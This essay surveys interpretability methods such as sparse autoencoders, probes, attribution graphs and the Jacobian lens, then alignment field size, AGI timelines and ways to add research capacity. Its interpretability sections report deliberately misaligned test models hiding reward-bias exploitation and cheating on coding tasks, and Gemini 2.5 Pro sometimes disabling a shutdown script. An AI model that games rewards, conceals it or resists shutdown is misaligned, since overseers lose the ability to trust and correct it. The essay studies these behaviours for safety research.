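A flat plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose a network instead represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives $-\tfrac12$, which the network can treat as zero. If two features are active at once, each reads as $\tfrac12$. If all three are active, they cancel out and each reads as 0. The scheme works well when few features are active at a time. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, a network can fit an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

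Researchers who want to undo superposition have to guess the directions from the activations alone. They also have to hope that the network represents its concepts as directions, since a method that looks only for directions will miss or break up anything stored in another form.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. It first computes a list of feature strengths, $f$, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

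$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. Training adjusts the tables of weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features. Researchers keep the columns of $W_d$ at a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the second term by making $f$ small and $W_d$ large.

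The penalty distorts the result. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of true strength $a$, and the dictionary has the right direction for it. The autoencoder records the strength $f$ that minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 is recorded as 0.8, and a feature weaker than 0.2 is recorded as 0. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by capping the number of active features, but they still discard the weakest features when there are more than the cap allows.

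The discarded part contains meaningful concepts as well as noise. Nanda and his team note that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error term. Barez and colleagues list further failures: some dictionary entries never activate, some duplicate each other, and autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. In another failure, called absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. An "animal" feature might not activate when the text mentions elephants, because a separate "elephant" feature already covers them. This is worrying for safety, since a feature labelled "deception" could fail to activate during a kind of deception that has its own feature.

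Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders and came to regret how it had measured progress. It had tried to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features were useful. In March 2025 the team published a more practical comparison, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The rival method was a linear probe, which learns one direction $w$ from labelled examples and estimates the probability of harmful intent as

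$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

Nanda and colleagues expected a classifier built from a few readable autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar requests better than an ordinary probe. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. The autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. The team mentions one favorable result, in which autoencoder features seemed better for spotting personal information, though not on English text alone.

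In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". But a probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. Autoencoders have been more useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it knows facts about a person. The DeepMind comparison is therefore weak evidence about autoencoders' value for finding unknown dangers. It counts against the hope that their features are the network's basic units, because a description in the right units should have lost less information.

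### Circuits and attribution graphs

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, so researchers look for *circuits*, small sets of connected parts that carry out a particular task. The main test is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that call for different answers, copies one part's activity from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) calls this the gold standard for showing that a part causes a behaviour, but lists as a limitation that the number of combinations to test grows very quickly.

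In 2022, researchers used similar methods to explain how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit that picks "Mary" contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The circuit left out the multilayer perceptrons, which make up a large part of every layer.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, brought circuit analysis to much larger models. The researchers first replace the model's multilayer perceptrons with a substitute made of sparse features, trained to produce the same outputs. For a given prompt they then hold the attention patterns fixed. With those fixed, the input to each feature $t$ becomes a simple sum over earlier features,

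$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to t} + \text{error terms},$$

where $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly it feeds into $t$. The researchers draw the contributions as a graph, prune the small ones and group similar features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas becoming active and then leading to "Austin". They confirmed such steps by changing the features and watching the answer change. The graphs could also contradict a model's own account. When the model added two numbers, its explanation of its method had little to do with the computation inside it.

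Each simplification removes part of the explanation. The graph describes the substitute model, which may reach the same output in a different way from the original. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph does not explain why the model attended to one word and not another. It also covers a single prompt, so it gives no direct evidence about a dangerous behaviour that another prompt would trigger. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. That success rate is good for a new scientific instrument but far too low to certify that a model has no hidden goal.

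### The cost of finding the right circuit

Finding circuits may be hard even with perfect features. A network with 1,000 parts has $2^{1000}$ subsets, so a researcher cannot find the smallest one that reproduces a behaviour by trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of this search are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory. Several remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough.

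The hardest versions of the circuit-finding problem require a circuit that works on every input. Solving them means searching through the possible circuits and, for each candidate, searching for inputs on which it fails. Researchers avoid the second search by testing on a sample of prompts, but then they know only that the circuit explains those prompts.

Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest searches are feasible. Their hardness results, like the complexity results about safety proofs, concern the worst case, so they are better evidence against a general algorithm for finding the best circuit in any network than against patient study of a particular network. They apply equally to human and AI researchers, so they give no reason to prefer the AI-assisted route.

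### Training models that people can read

Another response is to train networks that are easier to understand. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, describes his team's work on this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. They then removed everything a given task did not need and studied what was left.

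Gao reports that about half a dozen neurons and attention channels were enough to explain behaviours roughly as complex as the Mary-and-John task. The 2022 circuit had more than 24 heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The team also used a somewhat stricter test. They switched off each part outside the circuit by replacing its activity with its average over all kinds of training text, whereas the earlier work averaged over sentences built for the task. A person can often fully understand one of the resulting circuits with a day's work.

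Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much less readable than those in the chosen circuits, and his team did not test the models with *causal scrubbing*, the strictest test available. Causal scrubbing replaces activity throughout a network with activity from other inputs, choosing replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is right, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

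Gao accepts that this method cannot itself scale to the most capable models. His nearer-term goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which might reveal recurring patterns that help people understand GPT-2. He also suggests linking a sparse model to a small part of an existing one. So far his team has shown that complete explanations of small behaviours are possible when people control the training, but not that this kind of control is practical for a competitive model.

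### Words a model is ready to use

The strongest result of 2026 came from a method that does not attempt full coverage. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched inside Anthropic's models for concepts that a model could put into words, even if it didn't.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what would happen to a model's later words if its activity at some layer changed slightly. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The lens averages the effect of a small change on the final layer, for that token and all later ones, over 1,000 prompts:

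$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into words, gives a ranked list of vocabulary items. Averaging over prompts separates the model's general tendency to mention something from effects specific to one context. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25 at once, can describe. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activity.

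Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently computing $3^2 - 2$. It copied the sentence correctly, and over the word "crookedly" the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport. It was about to answer "Soccer", but when they swapped the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

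To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activity, the researchers split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variance. When they scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps, the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they also stopped the outside part from re-entering the J-space at later layers, its effect fell to zero.

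Much of the model's ordinary skill does not depend on this channel. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model reading a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but continued the passage in Spanish. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using its J-space still talked normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

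Gurnee and colleagues also tested models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in its training scores, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Even when the model was asked for 17 times 23, its J-space contained the words "reward" and "bias". Neither word appeared in a normal version of the model, and an older lens that skips the Jacobian did not show them in the misaligned one. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its J-space as it began to answer, while an unaltered model showed essentially none.

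These words are weaker evidence of intent than they look. In the cheating model, they were already common after it had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect those documents. Nanda, who contributed to the same commentary, warns that building such test models tends to make them think constantly about the narrow subject of their training. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and to miss concepts that no single token expresses. The lens also finds the quantities a model is working with but reveals little about how the model computes them.

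Nanda was nonetheless convinced that the shared working memory exists, and he replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. When the model was predicting a country's capital, swapping the country in the middle layers worked better than swapping the capital. This is evidence against a simpler explanation he had considered for some of the swaps, that replacing "France" with another country changes the predicted capital only because the directions for France and Paris are similar.

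This is the best recent news for human-led interpretability because, if a model has to use a small, readable channel whenever it deliberates, people may be able to catch a deliberate plot without understanding the other 90% of its activity. But in the same experiments, routine skills depended little on the channel, so a model that had practised deception until it became routine might not need to deliberate about it. Nobody has shown this happening, but a safety case based on the J-space would have to rule it out.

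### Pragmatists and the case for full understanding

By late 2025, Nanda's team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, chooses a measurable task on today's models as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, and they did not need to examine the network's internals.

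Their best argument is that interpretability researchers easily fool themselves. A beautiful explanation may be wrong or useless, and the team learned far less from improving autoencoder scores than from practical comparisons. They suspect that networks combine clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour with many messy rules that also affect performance. Nearly all the field's successes concern the clear structure. They do not rule out reaching complete understanding with more time, but they think very capable AI may arrive soon and that handling it safely does not require near-complete understanding.

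Nanda told 80,000 Hours that if people get the early stages right, they can be fairly confident that a given system is not sabotaging them, and perhaps even more confident about the next generation. On that view, interpretability helps people use trusted systems to work on later ones. This may be a sensible use of interpretability, but it is no longer a human-led route to aligning superintelligence.

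Gao defends the original goal. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a debugger lets the programmer see at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argues that if people know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give warning before it fails. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it runs can't predict when it will break again. This second argument seems to me his strongest, because the systems that matter most do not exist yet.

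He denies that the ambitious programme lacks feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real activity with the activity the explanation predicts, then measuring how much worse the model performs. Every current method scores zero on the strictest measures proposed, so researchers use weaker measures and try to work up to the stricter ones.

A commenter on Gao's essay replied that full human understanding is impossible because a capable AI contains more detail than a person can hold. Answering one question at a time does not help much, the commenter argued, because people can't be sure of any answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The commenter had once hoped that heuristic arguments would solve this problem but had found them hard to apply to real networks. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts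 often compensate, so an important part can look unimportant. The commenter still wanted the research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems.

Another commenter defended ambitious work by arguing that pragmatic methods may stop working once developers rely on them. If developers repeatedly change a model until a warning signal disappears, they may end up with a model that hides the signal. Understanding the cause would let them fix the problem directly. The same commenter called an agenda promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour". Pragmatists consider ten years a long time, and using AI labour would mean that humans do only part of the work.

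Critics have attacked the pragmatic position from both sides. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers who look inside models compete on scores with people who don't, they will keep the methods that score best rather than the ones that explain the model. The shutdown case fits the first criticism. The Sonnet 4.5 case partly answers it, because intervening on the model's internals revealed something the ordinary tests had missed. However, Nanda's team cautions that the pattern subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it could have caused some of the bad behaviour, though they doubt it did.

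The pragmatic group is fairly small, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers according to *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a page of the annual Shallow Review. The review counted more in reverse-engineering. Nanda's team is unsure whether too many people do ambitious work, because researchers often discuss complete reverse-engineering but it is less clear how much of it they do.

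### How much of the work AI already does

Since at least 2023, researchers have used language models to label parts of networks. They show a model the passages that most strongly activate a neuron or feature and ask what the passages have in common. Naseem notes that such descriptions may be after-the-fact stories that are hard to validate.

People could label features without AI. At one minute each, a million features would take about eight working years, which a large company could pay for. Checking how the features relate to each other is a bigger obstacle. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and at a minute per pair, checking them would take about four million working years. The features in most pairs presumably have little to do with each other, but someone or something still has to find the pairs that matter.

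AI systems now also run parts of the investigation. Gurnee and colleagues gave the Jacobian lens to an automated auditing agent, a language model that looks for problems in another model. In Nanda's reading, the agent did moderately better with the lens than with sparse autoencoders in some settings and much worse in others, including cases where a model exploits flaws in its scoring. In some settings the lens matched natural-language autoencoders, which train a language model to describe an activation in words. The answers treated as correct in the comparison were uncertain because they relied on such descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that a model that puts activations into words can invent the thoughts people hoped to monitor.

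Some of this work is still human-led, because a person would notice a mistake. When someone reads a list of 20 words from the Jacobian lens, makes a guess and tests it by swapping a direction, the AI has at most saved some time. The same is true if a language model proposes the guess, because the experiment can still refute it. The analysis of Gao's small circuits is clearly human-led, since a person can check every part.

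Spot checks offer less protection as the number of features grows. Suppose AI labels a million features and people check a random thousand. The people will get a good estimate of the overall error rate, but if ten features are dangerous and all ten have harmless labels, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 1%. A safety verdict based on those labels would depend on the AI that wrote them. Researchers can reduce that dependence by testing labels through interventions, particularly for features that affect important decisions, but they would still need a trustworthy way to identify those features.

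Interpretability methods that people can fully check currently work only on small models or selected behaviours. Proposals for covering a whole frontier model usually rely on AI for much of the analysis. Wentworth's claim could still hold in principle, because an AI could help build a tool whose results people then verify themselves. But the tool he envisaged would have to expose a hidden goal in a system that might be trying to conceal it, and no existing method has passed such a hard test.

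## Time, people and the amount of work required

Nanda's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering partly because it expects very capable AI soon. The same concern applies to every human-led approach, since even a correct theory of agents could be useless if researchers finish it after someone has built a superintelligence. Whether human-led research finishes in time depends on how much work remains, how many people do it and how long they have.

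MIRI (2024) draws the bleakest conclusion, that alignment research is "very unlikely" to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It argues that present understanding falls vastly short of what smarter-than-human systems require, and that most of the field either works on something other than the core difficulties or assumes them away. In late 2023 it polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across domains. The median answer was nine years, or about 2032, the mean was 14.6 years, and one person said 52. MIRI became more pessimistic about technical research succeeding unless governments gave the field more time.

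MIRI's leaders disagree about what the extra time would achieve. Nate Soares, co-author of the shutdown work, has described alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field. He is less hopeful because hardly anyone works on the hard parts, and because people would have to master general intelligence before they had spent much time with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer believes that civilisation as it stands would succeed even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, since its institutions can't tell real alignment research from bogus research. A long delay and better-chosen projects might be enough if Soares is right, but not if Yudkowsky is.

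### Who does the work

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure was about 300 in 2022, and McAleese's fitted curve grows by 21% a year.

Only 14 of the 600, or about 2% of the field, work on theory. Eight are at the organisations on the list that still do agent foundations, four are at ARC, one is at ARIA, and the other is Byrnes. Organisations listed under interpretability have 122 people.

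These numbers are rough. McAleese put each organisation in a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability, while the 30 at Google DeepMind, including Nanda's team, count as miscellaneous. The list omits Wentworth and Lorell. It gives Dovetail five people, although Dovetail's leader, commenting on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, put the average for 2024 at two. One commenter noticed that McAleese had always revised past years' numbers upward, and inferred that the current total might be 50–100% too low.

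An annual survey of the field sorts researchers by agenda instead of by employer. Its estimates for 2025 include these:

| Line of research | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme | 3 |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions, including condensation | 1–10 |
| Heuristic arguments | 1–10 |
| Byrnes's work on human social motives | 1–5 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 |
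| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2–20 |
| AIs supervising the improvement of other AIs | 1–10 |
| AI-written explanations of AIs | 15–30 |

The first five rows total between 7 and 38 people. The last three, which belong to the AI-assisted route, total between 18 and 60, so that route also has few specialists. But it can draw on far more people inside the AI companies. The same survey lists more than 500 people as working on adjusting models by further training, and most of the industry as working on ways to use existing models to align later ones.

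The clearest public funding figures cover single organisations. ARIA's planned budget for Safeguarded AI is larger than MIRI's budgets for 2019 to 2024 combined, which suggests that governments will pay for human-led work when it includes an engineering programme.

### Whether anyone has tried the core problem

A commenter on MIRI's announcement thought its pessimism was premature. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people have ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them share the same philosophical assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never reached the full theory. A field held back by such assumptions looks stuck from outside until somebody finds the right concepts, and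 then it moves quickly. The commenter thought researchers might solve technical alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner.

This is a good reason not to infer from a few failed programmes that the problem is impossible, but it is a weaker reason to expect success within a decade. Able people pursued the mistaken idea of the ether for longer than most forecasters think alignment researchers have left, and a list of famous breakthroughs leaves out the problems that remained unsolved.

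People who agree that the core problem is neglected disagree about what it is. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that barely anyone is working on the core difficulties of aligning superhuman systems, but its examples of misdirected effort include "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. MIRI's theorists would consider some of that theory core work. A funder who wanted to pay a hundred more people to work on the core problem would get conflicting advice about whom to hire.

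### Forecasts twenty years apart

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August 2026 the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

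One of its methods can be checked by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes engineers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their speed without it. He expects that gain to double every five months, and thinks the speed-up will be about 20-fold when the Automated Coder arrives. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the arrival in spring 2028. Using his lower bound of 1.04 for the present speed-up, and keeping the other numbers, moves the date to spring 2030. The date is therefore not very sensitive to how useful AI is today, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the gain keeps doubling.

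The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), gets much later dates for a different event. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026, whose definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, although medians from different people don't combine exactly.

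An Automated Coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 are compatible, because automating software engineering is a much smaller achievement than outperforming most professionals in law, medicine and management. But the definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project and the panel mainly disagree about whether automated coding would soon lead to AI that can do everything else. The Project also forecasts an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI. One of its forecasters considers it quite unlikely that this would take more than five years after the Automated Coder, once AI also speeds up work on hardware.

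The two groups' forecasts also depend on different conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates do not account for any government slowdown. The panel's median years exclude cases in which AGI does not arrive this century.

The deadline for human-led research falls between the arrival of the Automated Coder and that of a system that people can no longer correct. If it comes in three years, a field that starts with 600 people and grows by 21% a year would do about 2,400 researcher-years of work. If it comes in 2050, the same growth rate would produce about 300,000 researcher-years, but the field would have to grow to about 58,000 people. With no growth, the totals are 1,800 and 14,400. The later deadline therefore allows at least eight times as much labour, and possibly more than a hundred times as much.

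### How much a doubling helps

Lifland and Wentworth disagreed partly over how much of the work weak AIs could do. If AI contributes a share $f$ of the output and people produce as much as before, total output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

A share of 50% doubles output, 90% multiplies it by ten, and 99% by a hundred. Most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points, which is why it mattered that Lifland considered 90% possible and why Wentworth was unimpressed by 50%.

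According to Lifland's summary *Discussion on utilizing AI for alignment*, Wentworth expected the field either to succeed or to fall short by a factor of more than ten. He argued that researchers usually choose problems they have a fair chance of solving and drop those that prove too hard. They work on alignment because it is important, so nothing has matched its difficulty to their abilities, and it would be a huge coincidence if the work required were within a factor of two of the work people can do.

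A toy model makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose the work still needed is somewhere between $10^3$ and $10^9$ researcher-years, and every tenfold step within that range is equally likely. The range is purely illustrative, and nobody has measured it. If the available labour is $S$ researcher-years, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{\log_{10} S - 3}{6}.$$

If people can supply $10^4$ researcher-years, they succeed alone with probability 1/6, or 16.7%. Doubling the labour raises this to 21.7%, a tenfold increase raises it to 33.3%, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 50%. On these assumptions, Wentworth is right that a doubling rarely changes the outcome, since it adds five percentage points, and Lifland is also right that the larger multipliers would matter a great deal.

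The conclusion changes with the range:

| Work needed (researcher-years) | People alone | 2x | 10x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ to $10^9$ | 16.7% | 21.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
| $10^3$ to $10^6$ | 33.3% | 43.4% | 66.7% | 100% |
| $10^4$ to $10^6$ | 0% | 15.1% | 50% | 100% |
| $10^6$ to $10^9$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the work needed is between $10^4$ and $10^6$ researcher-years, doubling the work supplied raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points instead of five. Wentworth's coincidence argument therefore depends on having almost no idea how hard the problem is. Anyone with evidence that narrows the range to amounts near what people can supply should care more about modest help.

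The essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) looks for such evidence in history. It estimates that steam-engine safety took 15,000–30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. It puts alignment work so far at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a midpoint of about 10,000. All these figures are rough chatbot estimates, and those for the alignment total differed several-fold between chatbots.

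Suppose the midpoint is right and people can supply another 10,000 researcher-years. If alignment is as hard as steam-engine safety, between 5,000 and 20,000 remain, so people would either succeed alone or need at most twice as much labour. If it is as hard as Apollo, they would need about 350 times as much labour, and even a hundredfold increase would not be enough. The essay's author guesses that the field is about 10% of the way there, or perhaps 20% leaving aside the detailed routine work. Those guesses leave 40,000 to 90,000 researcher-years, four to nine times what people can supply, so a tenfold increase would be enough but a doubling would not. The author calls the 10% a gut feeling, but the disagreement between Lifland and Wentworth depends on estimates of this kind.

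Assuming a supply of $10^4$ researcher-years favours the human-led route. At current growth, the whole technical field would take about seven and a half years to provide it, and that includes people who test models or work on AI oversight. If their number grew at the same rate, the 14 people at theory organisations would do about 420 researcher-years of work in ten years. This is below the bottom of the widest range, so their chance of success in the model is zero. That lower limit is arbitrary, and a problem that needs one good idea might take far less than a thousand researcher-years. Still, a human-led plan that relies on theory alone depends on the problem being small or its few researchers being unusually well chosen.

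### When more labour does not help

The formula for output also depends on what "a share of the work" means. Lifland spoke of a share of productivity, for which $1/(1-f)$ is plain bookkeeping. If AI instead speeds up half of the tasks researchers do now, the result depends on how well the fast tasks can make up for the slow ones. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses the formula

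$$U = M^{\beta},$$

where $M$ is the speed-up on coding, $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spend on it, and $U$ is the resulting speed-up of research. An eightfold speed-up on half the work gives a factor of about 2.8. This assumes that extra code can partly replace other work, for example when a researcher runs many cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about one. If no such replacement is possible, the researcher still spends half the old time on everything else and a sixteenth on coding, and output rises by a factor of only 1.8. For a programme like tiling, where the hard part is finding the right theorem to prove, the lower figure seems closer to the truth.

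Some work also has to happen in order. Logical induction had to exist before anyone could try to give its beliefs to a tiling agent, so hiring a second team in 2014 to start on the combination would not have helped. If, for example, useful progress grows only with the square root of labour, a hundred times as many researchers make ten times as much progress, and the chances in the first row of the table fall to 19%, 25% and 33% for the three multipliers. In the extreme case, where each step takes a year and needs the one before it, extra workers add nothing, and only more calendar time or faster thinking would help.

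*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses P versus NP as its example of a problem whose solution money cannot easily speed up. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The essay estimates that mathematicians have spent only 3,000–6,000 person-years on it in 55 years, because very few people have the skill or the motivation to work on it. Its author doubts that alignment is like this. In most fields, safety comes from many layers of precautions rather than a single great discovery. The Godzilla argument is a reason for caution here, since layers help much less if one clever system can defeat them all in the same way.

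### More researchers

Growing the field faster is the most ordinary way to increase human capacity, but the benefits come slowly. The same essay calculates that if the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, the total work done will be two and a half times as large in five years. A field that is 10% done now would then be 25% done. If growth rose immediately to 50% a year, the total would be four times as large, and the field would be 40% done.

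Faster growth in the number of researchers helps much less on a shorter deadline. Over three years, a field of 600 people does about 2,400 researcher-years of work if it grows by 21% a year, and about 3,500 if it grows by 50%. In the toy model with the widest range, the faster growth raises the chance of success from 6% to 9% over three years, and from 21% to 32% over ten.

There is no obvious shortage of applicants. Applications to MATS, a research training programme, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later, and according to the essay, money limits the intake, since there are enough candidates and mentors. But new researchers need years to become useful, especially in theory. One commenter on MIRI's strategy suggested trying an intensive programme as long as a degree before giving up on ordinary human ability. If such a programme opened in 2027, its first students would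 graduate after 2030, which is too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right. Many of them would also learn their teachers' assumptions, which is a drawback if the field needs people who think differently.

### A halt or a slowdown

Delaying superintelligence would help every human-led programme, including those whose steps have to happen in order. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If governments aren't ready for that, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI gives no date by which research would be finished. It admits that its policy efforts are very unlikely to succeed, but pursues them because every other plan it knows of looks worse.

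Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a more detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project. In its scenario, the United States and China take joint control of new AI chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The two governments then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence does not arrive before 2040, roughly a decade later than on the path the plan is meant to avoid.

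The plan's designers doubt such a deal could last much longer than a decade or two. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, but the 2015 agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The designers expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and estimate that a cheating country would need a little over ten years to build a dangerous AI with the rest. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so a system that now needs a huge data centre might eventually need only equipment that is easy to hide.

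In the toy model, ten extra years raise the chance of success more than any realistic amount of hiring. If the deadline moves from three years away to thirteen, and the field keeps growing by 21% a year, its output rises from 2,400 to about 34,000 researcher-years and the chance of success rises from 6% to 26%. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* suggests a shorter international pause of "a few more years" near human-level AI. Three extra years would raise the chance to about 14%. A pause would also let researchers abandon a wrong approach and start again, a benefit the model leaves out.

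However, expert-level AIs would do most of the alignment work during Plan A's pause, which would come late enough for governments to keep an enormous number of them under guard in data centres. A halt designed for human-led research could start at today's level of AI, with less risk from the systems themselves. But it would forgo the medical and economic benefits that help win support for Plan A, so a government might find it harder to sustain for ten years.

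### Enhanced people and emulated brains

Besides asking for more time, Soares and Yudkowsky think that humanity should make people smarter before it attempts technical alignment. Soares has suggested that researchers now trying to build AGI could turn to cognitive enhancement or whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer). He argues that both carry far less risk than building AGI, and that it is much clearer what success would look like.

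Commenters on MIRI's strategy disagreed about how soon intelligence enhancement could work. One thought that selecting embryos over several generations was feasible but would take decades or longer, and that gene editing was infeasible because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. Another replied that editing the variants already known could raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though the gain in an adult would probably be much smaller. That figure is extrapolated from statistical associations, and nobody has tested it in a child. Even if it is right, a child conceived in 2027 could hardly begin a research career before 2050. Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but its supporters speak of the next few decades rather than years.

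Brain emulation needs scans far finer than anyone can make today. If it worked, a fast enough computer could run a researcher's mind at many times normal speed, which could help with problems whose steps have to happen in order. But one commenter objected that an emulated mind that has lived for thousands of subjective years, with patches and improvements along the way, is in effect a superintelligent AI with an unusually messy design. Its owners would need to check that it still wanted what the original person wanted, which is close to the problem they hoped it would solve. Another commenter opposed emulation because whoever owned the server would have absolute power over the person running on it.

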